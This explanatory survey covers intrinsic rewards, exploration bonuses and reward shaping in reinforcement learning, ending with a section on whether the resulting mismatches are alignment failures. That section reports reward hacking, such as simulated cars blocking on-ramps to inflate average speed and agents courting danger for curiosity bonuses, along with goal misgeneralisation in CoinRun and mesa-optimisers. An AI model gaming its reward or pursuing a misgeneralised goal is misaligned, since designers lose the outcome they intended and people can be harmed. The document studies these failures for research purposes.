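By this definition, a reward is good only for a particular agent and range of environments. A reward that is optimal for one agent can be poor for another, and it can be useless outside that range.

One of their experiments closely resembles free play. A simulated animal lives on a grid of 36 squares, with boxes in two corners. A closed box contains food. When the animal opens a box, it stays half-open for one step, and the animal must eat in that step, before the food escapes. Open boxes close again at random. Fitness is the number of times the animal eats. In one version, food appears only in the second half of a life of 20,000 steps, so nothing the animal does in the first half can raise its fitness directly.

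Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions, which assigned numbers between −1 and 1 to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. The best one gave −0.01 when the animal was hungry and a box was half-open, and −0.05 when it was hungry otherwise. The animal was always hungry during the first half, so it had only this difference of 0.04 to learn from, yet it learned to open boxes. As soon as food appeared, it ate at a nearly constant rate. With the best reward that depended only on eating, the animal had to discover after food appeared that opening boxes led to food.

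The search scored each reward on whole lives, including the half with food, and food was always in boxes even though the boxes' locations changed. The winning reward therefore contained knowledge about the coming task, as the rewards for touch and for tidy arrangements do, even though nobody had specified that boxes were interesting. A designer who has no idea what tasks will come can't run this search.

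### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

A designer can reward an agent with the same score used to judge it, such as 1 for each worm that a simulated bird eats. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, conjecture that this is the best reward for an agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan, but that a limited agent often does better with a different one.

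In one experiment, the bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked. It learns a model of the environment and plans with it as if its current observation contained everything relevant. Sorg and colleagues searched rewards of the form

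$$r = \beta_E\,\mathbf{1}[\text{just ate}] + \beta_c\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{c}\Bigr)$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this state. Repeating an action immediately earns no bonus, while taking one after ten steps earns 0.9 times $\beta_c$. The best weights they found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
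|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Limited bird, designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Limited bird, best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Bird that tracks which corridors it has checked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird did far worse than random movement. A likely reason is that it kept returning to where it had last eaten, because its model still gave some chance of food there. But no worm can appear there until the bird has eaten somewhere else. The bonus sends the bird to whichever corridor it has gone longest without visiting, which makes up for much of the missing memory.

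This bonus recovers over time, whereas a bonus for surprise or rare states fades. That suits the environment, because the food keeps moving, so the bird should never stop exploring. A fading bonus would probably have helped at first and then left the bird with its old problem.

In a further experiment, the best reward penalized the model's prediction error, which curiosity rewards usually encourage. This environment has a dark room in the middle with two squares that the bird can't tell apart, so its model stays inaccurate there. A reward for prediction error would have encouraged the bird to stay in the room, where it couldn't learn. With the designer's reward, the bird repeatedly entered and left the room on the same side, expecting that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward put a weight of −0.963 on the model's error and a small positive weight on actions the bird had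 rarely tried. With this reward, the bird gathered enough data to build a model and avoided the room. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 under the designer's reward and 0.0903 for the best agent that avoids the room.

The same weights also worked in an environment where a giant fan blew the bird away from the worm. The bird got 0.078 worms per step there, nearly as many as with weights chosen for that environment. This suggests that a reward that suits an agent's weakness can work in more than one environment, although these two were tiny and had much in common.

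The advantage of a different reward should shrink as agents improve. Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. Changing the reward had no effect when the bird planned zero steps, because it moved at random anyway, or when it planned eight or more, because it could always foresee reaching the worm. In between, a better reward sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning.

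Such searches take a lot of computation because every candidate reward needs its own simulated lifetimes. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) instead adjusts the reward gradually, using what the agent experiences during its life. This still requires the designer's score to tell which adjustments are improvements.

### Novelty search and its conditions

Sometimes a task reward misleads an agent even when it contains plenty of detail. In a maze, a reward for getting closer to the goal draws a robot into any dead end that happens to be near it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, dropped the goal from the score completely. Their method evolves small neural networks that steer a simulated robot, with the highest-scoring networks producing the next generation. The score for a network whose attempt ends at position $x$ is the average distance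 to the $k$ nearest end positions $\mu_i$ among current and archived attempts:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

This resembles the nearest-neighbour reward of Liu and Abbeel, but it compares whole attempts instead of single moments.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in a hard maze with dead ends close to the goal. It found a network that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for evolution that rewarded closeness to the goal and 4 of 40 for evolution with random selection. In an easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both always found a solution, but novelty search took about 18,000 attempts on average and rewarding closeness took about 56,000. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Novelty search produced gaits that covered 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres when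 evolution rewarded distance walked. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) used two even more deceptive mazes, which novelty search solved in 85 and 48 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal never solved either.

Novelty search depends heavily on what limits the robot's behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, hardly better than the 2 of 100 for rewarding closeness to the goal. The robot could end each attempt at a new spot in the empty space outside without learning anything about the maze. A robot arm with a large volume of air around it has much the same problem, because it can keep reaching new positions in that air.

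Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. It succeeded in 11 of 40 runs when two attempts counted as different only if they ended at different distances from the goal, because that description treats opposite ends of the maze as the same place. Recording only which of 16 large squares the robot ended in did much less damage. The method still solved the maze, but needed about three times as many attempts.

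The standard for success in these results is also generous, because a run succeeds if just one of up to 250,000 attempts reaches the goal, and every attempt has to be checked. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty gives no incentive to refine a solution, and suggest following novelty search with ordinary optimisation. The average successful run in the hard maze took about 35,000 attempts. At ten seconds per attempt, a real robot would need about four days of continuous movement.

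Researchers still study novelty search without objectives. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) runs it on several deceptive mazes together, sometimes using the same maze with different starting points or targets.

### What new information is worth

Neither novelty nor prediction error measures how much an experience will help the agent. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Aly Lidayan, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell define this value by treating learning itself as a decision problem. The state in this problem consists of the physical state $s$ and the history $h$ of everything the agent has observed. Each action changes both. The best policy for this problem is the best way to explore and learn, given the probabilities of the environments the agent might be in.

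Let $V^*(s,h)$ be the expected return of that ideal learner, and let $h_0$ be the history at the start, when it has learned nothing. The value splits into two parts:

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

The value of opportunity is what the physical situation is worth to an agent that has only its initial beliefs. The value of information is how much the agent's experience changes that worth.

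Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed brings a reward of 21 per step. With a probability of 10 percent, a nearby bush has food worth 150 per step, and otherwise it has none. Moving between the plants costs 5, and the discount factor is 0.95. Staying on the weed forever is worth $21/(1-0.95) = 420$. The alternative is to go to the bush, try eating, and return to the weed if the bush is empty:

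$$-5 + 0.95\Bigl[0.1\cdot\tfrac{150}{0.05} + 0.9\bigl(0 - 0.95\cdot 5 + 0.95^2\cdot 420\bigr)\Bigr] \approx 600$$

So the caterpillar should investigate, although it will probably find nothing.

Many common learning algorithms would not try the bush, because they compare fixed policies under their current beliefs. Going to the bush and staying there is worth $-5 + 0.95 \cdot 15/0.05 = 280$, so such an algorithm chooses the weed and never finds out about the bush. This value leaves out the caterpillar's ability to change its mind. A one-time exploration bonus of 150 for reaching the bush can correct the mistake by making the trip look better than staying at the weed.

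To see the split with the same numbers, suppose the caterpillar is on the weed and already knows what is in the bush. Its value of opportunity is still 600. If the bush has food, its total value is $-5 + 0.95 \cdot 3000 = 2845$, so the information is worth $2845 - 600 = 2245$. If the bush is empty, its total value is 420, so the information is worth $420 - 600 = -180$. This is negative because learning that the bush is empty lowers the value the caterpillar can expect, even though it also saves a wasted trip. On average, knowing in advance is worth about 62.

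A bonus is misleading when it is high where both kinds of value are low. A noisy TV adds new observations to the agent's history at every step, but none of them helps the agent earn more reward, so the value of information stays at zero while the prediction error stays high. Similarly, an arm that tries new postures in empty air learns little of value if its likely tasks involve a drawer.

Some rewards reflect the value of opportunity instead. A penalty for surprise can keep a driverless car away from erratic vehicles, which are often dangerous. But if the penalty also counted changing advertisements as surprising, the car would avoid Times Square. *BAMDP Shaping* describes empowerment as a mixture of the two kinds of value, information and opportunity. One term encourages the agent to try different actions, which brings information, and the other discourages states where its actions no longer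 have predictable effects, because those states are often bad.

Nobody could calculate these values for a real robot, since that would require the ideal learner and the correct probabilities for every possible environment. The split helps explain why a bonus fails, and helps a designer who knows something about the tasks choose a better one.

### Why a potential leaves the best policy alone

A designer who can't find a good bonus may still be able to prevent a poor one from doing lasting harm. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping does this when the agent has a task reward. Over $T$ steps, the discounted sum of what it adds to the rewards, with $\Phi$ as the potential, is

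$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes: the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If $\Phi$ is bounded, the first remaining term goes to zero as $T$ grows, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. In finite episodes, setting the potential to zero at the end gives the same result.

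Suppose the potential is 0 when a gripper is far from a drawer handle and 0.5 when it is close, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Moving close earns $0.99 \cdot 0.5 - 0 = 0.495$. Each further step beside the handle earns $0.99 \cdot 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.005$. Over an unlimited time, these penalties add up to $-0.495$ after discounting, so the arm gains nothing by moving close and hovering. If it received the 0.5 directly at every step, hovering would be worth about 50, far more than a single reward of 1 for opening the drawer.

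Ordinary novelty bonuses are not potential-based. Without discounting, any potential-based reward adds up to zero when the agent returns to its starting state, but a count-based bonus is always positive. For example, an arm that moves back and forth between two postures receives $1/\sqrt{n}$ for its $n$-th visit to each, so the tenth round trip still adds about 0.63. No score that depends only on posture could produce these bonuses, because the same posture would need a higher score after the trip than before it.

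### Potentials for what the agent has learned

*BAMDP Shaping* extends the method by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole history. The potential could be the number of different states the agent has visited, or the accuracy of its model. The sum still telescopes, so if a system searches for learning algorithms and judges each one over its whole lifetime, these bonuses don't change which algorithm is best.

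Most robots learn a policy by comparing returns over single episodes, and here a difficulty arises. At the end of an episode of $N$ steps that began with history $h_t$, the return is

$$G - \Phi(h_t) + \gamma^N\,\Phi(h_{t+N})$$

where $G$ is the task return. The designer shouldn't set the last term to zero, because the agent keeps what it has learned when the episode ends. A policy that learns more therefore still gets an advantage, possibly at the expense of the task.

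This advantage eventually disappears if the potential never decreases and has an upper limit. Suppose the potential rises from 0 towards a limit of 1. At most 100 episodes can raise it by 0.01 or more. After the last of these, the bonus gives the chosen policy an advantage of less than 0.01, so a policy that maximises the combined return comes within 0.01 of the best task return. The proof gives no way of knowing when that last episode will occur.

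Each condition rules out a familiar problem. The current prediction error goes up when the agent watches a noisy TV and down when it looks away, so the agent could collect the bonus again in every episode. The number of different pictures the agent has seen never goes down, but it can grow without limit if the supply of pictures is endless.

A small experiment with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10, shows the difference. When the bonus used the number of different levers tried as its potential, the agent explored more than it did without a bonus and then settled on the lever that gave 10. When the agent got a direct bonus for varied pulls, it kept leaving that lever to pull others.

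Prediction-error curiosity fluctuates, so it has to be reformulated before it can be used as a potential. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell split it into two parts. The first rewards unfamiliar states, using the error of a fixed model as an ordinary potential. The second rewards better predictions, using the highest accuracy so far on a fixed set of recorded events as a potential over the history. The designer can occasionally update the model and the set of events between episodes, as long as the accuracy has time to level off before the next update.

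The experimenters tried this on a row of eight states with a random "TV" near the start and the only reward at the far end. Over 20 runs, the agent with ordinary curiosity learned to watch the TV and collected almost no task reward. The agent with the rebuilt version found the reward sooner than an agent with no bonus, and kept collecting it. This is more a demonstration than a test, because the experimenters wrote the fixed model by hand and made its error larger in the half of the row that contained the reward, so the potential pointed towards the goal. A trained model could just as easily have its largest errors elsewhere.

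Their Mountain Car experiment is more realistic. A car in a valley loses 1 point per step until it reaches a flag on one hill, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope. They used the car's distance from the bottom of the valley in three ways, with ten runs each. As a direct reward, the distance helped the car climb early in training, but the car later learned to avoid the flag so it could keep collecting the reward. As an ordinary potential, it neither helped nor hurt, possibly because the car lost the bonus whenever it rolled back, so a harmless bonus can still be useless. As a potential based on the greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, it led the car to the flag sooner without any sign of avoiding it later. All three versions depended on someone knowing that distance from the valley floor was worth rewarding.

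### Turning the bonus down

A designer can also keep the bonus and change its weight. The usual method adds a fixed multiple of the intrinsic reward to the task reward, but the right multiple varies by task. Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues compared several exploration bonuses across Atari games. According to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025), none of them did better than occasionally taking a random action.

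In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), Chen, Hong and colleagues found much the same for random network distillation. Across 61 Atari games, an agent with this bonus had a 49 percent probability of scoring higher than an agent rewarded only with the game's score. The bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, and hurt in James Bond.

Their method, EIPO (extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation), starts from a constraint. Let $J_E$ be the expected task return and $J_{E+I}$ the expected return when the bonus is included. The agent should solve

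$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

EIPO lets the agent pursue the bonus only among policies that do the task as well as possible. Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone for comparison. The main policy receives $(1+\alpha)\,r^E + r^I$, where $r^E$ is the task reward and $r^I$ the bonus. When the main policy earns less task reward than the second one, $\alpha$ rises, which reduces the relative weight of the bonus, and when it earns more, $\alpha$ falls. The two policies take turns collecting data, which works only if they stay fairly similar.

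In a small test environment, Chen and colleagues placed objects at random in one corridor to attract a curious agent, and put the task reward in the opposite direction. An agent trained with random network distillation stayed among the objects. Under EIPO, $\alpha$ fell at first, which encouraged exploration, and rose after the agent had found the task reward.

Across the 61 games, EIPO had a 65 percent probability of scoring higher than training on the game's score alone. It also did better than a version that reduced the bonus on a fixed schedule. This is good evidence that adjusting the weight helps. But the constraint guarantees less in practice than in theory, because the main policy only has to match the second policy, which may be stuck with a poor strategy.

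EIPO also can't make up for a bonus that encourages the wrong exploration. Its gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced random network distillation with Pathak and colleagues' inverse-dynamics curiosity. Kayal and colleagues compared four intrinsic rewards in small grid worlds and found that counting states led to the best exploration when the agent received a compact description of the grid. When the agent received images instead, counting did much worse, and a reward for varied actions held up better.

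Researchers are still developing bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives an example of why they are needed from Montezuma's Revenge, where agents using random network distillation tend to seek out danger, a behavior known as "dancing with skulls".

### When there is no task reward

All of these guarantees concern the best policy for a task. In free play the task reward is zero throughout, so every policy has the same task return and there is no best policy to preserve.

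With an ordinary potential, every policy then has the same combined return, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so an arm that opens the drawer scores the same as one that waves in the air or one that never moves. In KeyChest, this shaping would remove the incentive to hover beside the chest, but also any incentive to look for the key.

A potential over the history can still drive play, because an episode that teaches the agent more ends with a higher potential, but the incentive disappears once the potential levels off. The theorem still holds, though it no longer rules out any behaviour. If every task return is zero, even an agent that watches a noisy TV forever is within 0.01 of the best. With EIPO, by contrast, the constraint is always satisfied because both sides are zero, so the agent maximises the intrinsic reward, however flawed that reward is.

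The guarantees become useful again when someone sets a task and the robot starts to practise it. The robot could then keep an exploration bonus without the risk that the bonus permanently changes what it learns to do.

For the play phase itself, a designer could return to the optimal reward problem and score each candidate reward by the robot's later performance on a sample of tasks, much as Singh and colleagues did with the boxes. Each candidate would need a complete period of play followed by tests, which is feasible in a fast simulator but very slow on a real arm. The winning reward might also suit only the tasks in the sample. To find out, the designer would have to keep some tasks out of the search, such as everything involving the drawer, and test the robot on them afterwards.

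## Is the mismatch an alignment failure?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. Whether an arm that earns a high intrinsic reward by waving in empty air counts as an alignment failure depends on the definition of reward hacking. Almost every intrinsic reward is hackable under the strictest definition, but under a looser one, many can't be hacked because they aren't proxies for a task. The practical risk depends more on what the robot retains from play and what it breaks while playing.

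### Almost every reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's expected returns under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

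The rewards are hackable if even one such pair exists. Otherwise they are unhackable, which means that raising the return under one can never lower it under the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but nothing for the kitchen. This reward is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms.

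The rewards in the unhackable case become hackable once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. Under the reward for attic and bedroom, the first policy gets 1 and the second gets 0.9, but their values to the owner are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stationary policies (those that depend only on the current state), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This still holds when only policies close to the best return are considered. Other unhackable pairs do exist for any finite set of policies that differ in what they visit.

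For free play, this means that any fixed intrinsic reward that distinguishes between policies is hackable with respect to at least one of two tasks, opening the drawer or closing it, however well the reward is designed. It can't rank all policies exactly as a reward for opening the drawer does and also exactly as a reward for closing it does. For a curiosity reward that fades, the result applies to the reward at a given moment.

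But the definition counts policies that no optimiser is likely to find, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it arguably too strict. A hackable reward may still do no harm in practice.

### Proxies that fail when optimised

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, first ask whether a reward was a reasonable stand-in for the true one. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward $\tilde R$ is an $r$-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward $R$, over the states and actions that the base policy visits, is $r > 0$. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for $\tilde R$ earns less true reward than the base policy:

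$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

In one of their simulations, a few automated cars drive among human drivers on a highway. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, total commute time falls as average speed rises. Cars optimised for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let the highway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380.

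Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how badly this can go. Let $g$ be the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, and $\tilde g$ its gain in the proxy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$g \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$ The divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's states and actions depart from those of the base policy. Take a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2. If $\chi^2$ is 6.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.625. If $\chi^2$ is 16, the bound is −0.5, so a loss is possible. When they penalised this divergence in the traffic simulation, the true reward was about −1,150, better than ordinary driving and not far from the −930 of cars trained on the true reward.

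Whether the arm at the desk is reward hacking depends on the base policy. If the base policy is random movement that never opens the drawer, the task reward is always zero and nothing can correlate with it, so a reward for surprise isn't a proxy for opening the drawer under this definition. An arm trained on that reward can't do worse than zero either, so it isn't reward hacking when it waves in the air. If the base policy is a person playing at the desk, the drawer opens often, and a reward for interesting images may well correlate with that. An arm that optimised this reward and opened the drawer less often than the person did would be reward hacking.

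This remedy is poorly suited to free play, however. Exploration is largely meant to find behaviors that the base policy never produces, but if a policy does any of them, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

### A reward that nobody meant as a goal

Someone who designs an exploration reward could fairly argue that a divergence between intrinsic reward and task success is not in itself an alignment failure. The reward is meant to produce useful experience, and designers don't value the robot's surprise for its own sake. The hungry bird that searched corridors for worms did better because its reward differed from its designer's goal. Laidlaw and colleagues' requirement that a proxy correlate with the true reward supports this view, as does Skalse and colleagues' advice to use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and to validate that policy before deploying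 it.

This seems right as long as the intrinsic reward is used only during play. It is less convincing when someone later reuses the reward or a policy trained on it. SENSEI's interest score, for example, is a trained network that a designer could easily use to judge progress on a task. An agent that maximised the score could then behave like the KeyChest agent, which hovered beside the chest. A reused policy can cause similar problems if its habit of leaving familiar positions carries an arm past its target. In both cases, the exploration reward has become part of the robot's goal without anyone choosing to make it so.

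In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) define three terms that are useful in this dispute. They study open-ended search, in which a system keeps producing new behaviours or designs without a fixed target. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter ultimately wants from the search, including that it does no harm. The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm rewards, and the *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents come to pursue. The explicit incentives are only a guess about what will eventually serve the ideal objective, so we should expect them to differ from the goal of any particular task. If play leaves the robot unprepared, the guess was wrong, which is a fairly ordinary design failure. A separate worry is that agent incentives can differ from the reward even when the reward was well chosen.

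### When the agent learns a different goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays capable in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result.

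In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that a policy can learn the wrong goal even when the designer's specification is correct, which separates this failure from reward hacking. A play-trained arm could fail in the same way. If the drawer is always on the right during play and supplies most of the disagreement reward, the policy may learn to reach right rather than for the drawer. If someone then turns the desk around, the arm reaches into empty air, even though the reward was a good measure of uncertainty.

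Training in varied environments is the obvious remedy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a stronger one: training the agent to minimise its worst shortfall from the best achievable return across environments. It proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist under approximate optimisation of the average return but not under this objective. In its grid worlds, existing methods of this type were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy the theorem requires.

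*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. The paper gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If the agent learned to search for routes to red things, then in a maze with blue doors and other red objects it would plan good routes to the red objects instead of the doors.

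We can't tell from the CoinRun agent's behaviour whether it searches in this sense, since a collection of learned reactions could also make it run to the right. The planner in CEE-US does search, but it isn't a mesa-optimiser, because programmers wrote both the search and its objective. After play, they could replace disagreement with a task reward, and the arm then pursued the task. That replacement would be harder if the objective were somewhere in the weights of a trained policy.

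### How to recognise a lasting motive

If the arm keeps exploring after the intrinsic reward is switched off, that is very little evidence that it has become curious. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a trained system's actions no longer depend on the training objective once training is over. A policy with fixed weights will carry on as before, whether it is pursuing a goal or merely repeating a habit.

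Langosco and colleagues use a more careful test, which compares two explanations of a recorded trajectory $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

One model treats the policy as pursuing some reward $R$, and the other treats it as a device $d$ that follows a fixed rule. The weights $\eta$ give the prior plausibility of each reward or rule. If the policy's behaviour in new environments is more probable on average under the first model, whose probability is $p_{\text{agt}}$, it looks directed at a goal. The exact calculation was feasible only in a grid world, but an experimenter can apply the same idea to a robot arm by moving the drawer or blocking the usual path to it. An arm that reaches the drawer by whatever route is open gives evidence of a goal, while one that repeats the same sweep does not.

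Lasting curiosity would be harder to establish than an attraction to drawers. An experimenter could let the arm open and explore one of two identical drawers, then close it and stop all further learning. A policy that reacts only to the current image could not tell the drawers apart. If the arm reliably went to the unopened drawer, whichever side it was on, and did the same with other objects, it must have some memory of what it had explored and a preference for what it had not. The experimenter could then offer a task reward for opening the familiar drawer and see whether the arm gives up some of that reward to try the other. If it still did so after extensive practice on the task, the case for a lasting motive would be strong. Someone would still have to examine the network to determine whether the policy searches internally.

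None of the play experiments described so far included this kind of test. In Groth and colleagues' long runs, particular behaviours kept disappearing as the reward for them faded, which is a weak reason to expect that further training would remove such a preference.

### What survives play

If a robot keeps only the recordings of its play, it carries over no objective from that play. The recordings may have gaps and may show the arm moving violently, but a later policy learns from the task reward which recorded actions to repeat. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a system of roughly this kind. A real robot arm plays unsupervised for up to eight hours, following randomly varied language instructions, and the recordings are used to train a world model.

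A world model has no preferences either, but it helps a robot pursue any objective more effectively, including a bad one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the reward model used for planning is biased, better predictions can lead to worse outcomes, because the policy plans more competently towards the wrong goal. At the desk, a task reward might check only that the drawer is open. A robot with a poor world model may fail to open it, while one with an excellent model may find the quickest pull, which also throws the blocks onto the floor.

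A skill is a saved way of acting, such as tugging hard on a handle, and something else determines when the robot uses it. The RATs system stores its skills as program code, so a person can at least read them before the robot uses them in a kitchen. People can't check skills this way when the skills are in a neural network trained to produce one of 50 distinguishable behaviours.

A reused policy retains the most from play, because it contains a tendency for every situation the robot meets. Heavy training on the task may overwrite these tendencies where the robot practises but leave them intact elsewhere, in the places that nobody tests. This is a reason to discard the play policy, or at least to test it in rearranged rooms, but without it the robot can also lose a useful start, as the walking robots might.

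### Giving play a purpose

A designer can address the mismatch in advance by telling the robot roughly what its play is for. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) built a formal framework around this idea in *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*. They argue that open-ended learning robots explore anything interesting and so acquire shallow knowledge of everything, which is of little use for the tasks a given person cares about.

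In this framework, a *purpose* is what a designer or user wants the robot to learn, do or avoid, stated independently of any particular setting. The robot's *desires* include needs that the designer builds in (keeping the battery charged, not hurting people) and missions that it learns from users' purposes. In each setting, a desire has to become a concrete *goal*. For example, "one to three fruits in a container" might mean apples in a basket in one house and pears in a carrier bag in another. The framework divides the alignment problem into four parts: matching the robot's desires to people's purposes, deciding between conflicting desires, turning desires into goals, and acquiring the competence to reach those goals.

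It also separates two standards of success. Let $S^G$ be the set of states that fulfil the purpose, $c(s)$ the robot's competence at reaching state $s$, and $\theta$ a threshold. In simplified form, the standards are

$$\exists\, s \in S^G:\; c(s) > \theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall\, s \in S^G:\; c(s) > \theta$$

An ordinary task requires only one good way of fulfilling its purpose, but a robot in free play may need all of them, because the user will choose a specific one later. Suppose four arrangements of blocks count as tidy, and the robot can produce them with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot succeeds if it needs only one arrangement and fails if it needs all four.

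Conflicts between desires are probably the hardest part. In one of the framework's scenarios, a user gives a robot a penalty of −10 for visiting a person at night and a reward of up to 1 for recharging at night. If the robot adds these up, eleven full-value recharges outweigh one unwanted visit. Baldassarre and colleagues therefore also consider a strict hierarchy, in which the robot must satisfy safety and ethical needs before other desires have any influence. This prevents such trade-offs, but a robot that can never be certain an action is safe might then hardly play.

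Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested a simple version on a simulated Kuka arm with three coloured cubes and two boxes. A user tells the robot what to learn, such as manipulating blue objects, and a language model picks out the relevant objects. Play then starts with the gripper near one of them. The intrinsic reward gives equal weight to ensemble disagreement, being within 15 centimetres of the object, and lifting it at least 5 centimetres.

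On goals that involved the chosen cube, the arm did better with this method than with LEXA, the disagreement-based method it builds on, or with a reimplementation of ALAN, which rewards changes in the surroundings. The arm learned to put the cube in a box, a task on which it made no progress with the other two methods, but it did somewhat worse on goals involving the other cube. Most conditions had only three training runs, and a reward for lifting is already a large hint about pick-and-place. The purpose also determined where the arm started, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward.

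That loss is a small example of what Ecoffet and colleagues call the tension between creativity and control. They compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including possibly dangerous discoveries. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on, and progress suffers. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations, but they suggest ways to measure how controllable a search is. One is to run the search for a while, copy it, continue the copies with different random seeds, and see how far they diverge. If twenty copies of a playing robot developed very different habits, we would learn little about the others by testing one.

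The way a robot is controlled may also need to change as it learns. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that guidance suited to an earlier stage can stop working later. For example, the distance rule in Cartoni and colleagues' reward helps an arm that never finds the cube, but it is no longer useful once the arm always finds it.

### Damage during play

Play on a real robot can do harm even when the reward matches the later tasks well, and discarding the policy afterwards doesn't undo that harm. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports several accidents with robots whose controlling agent writes its own programs. One robot hit a cabinet with the rear of its base while turning on the spot. It also overloaded a wrist by lifting a bucket while squatting. Another robot's elbow hit a camera. After each accident, the agent kept a rule for its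 later programs, such as checking the whole area that the base sweeps during a turn. Learning a rule only after an accident is reasonable when the robot might hit a cabinet, but unacceptable when it might hit a person.

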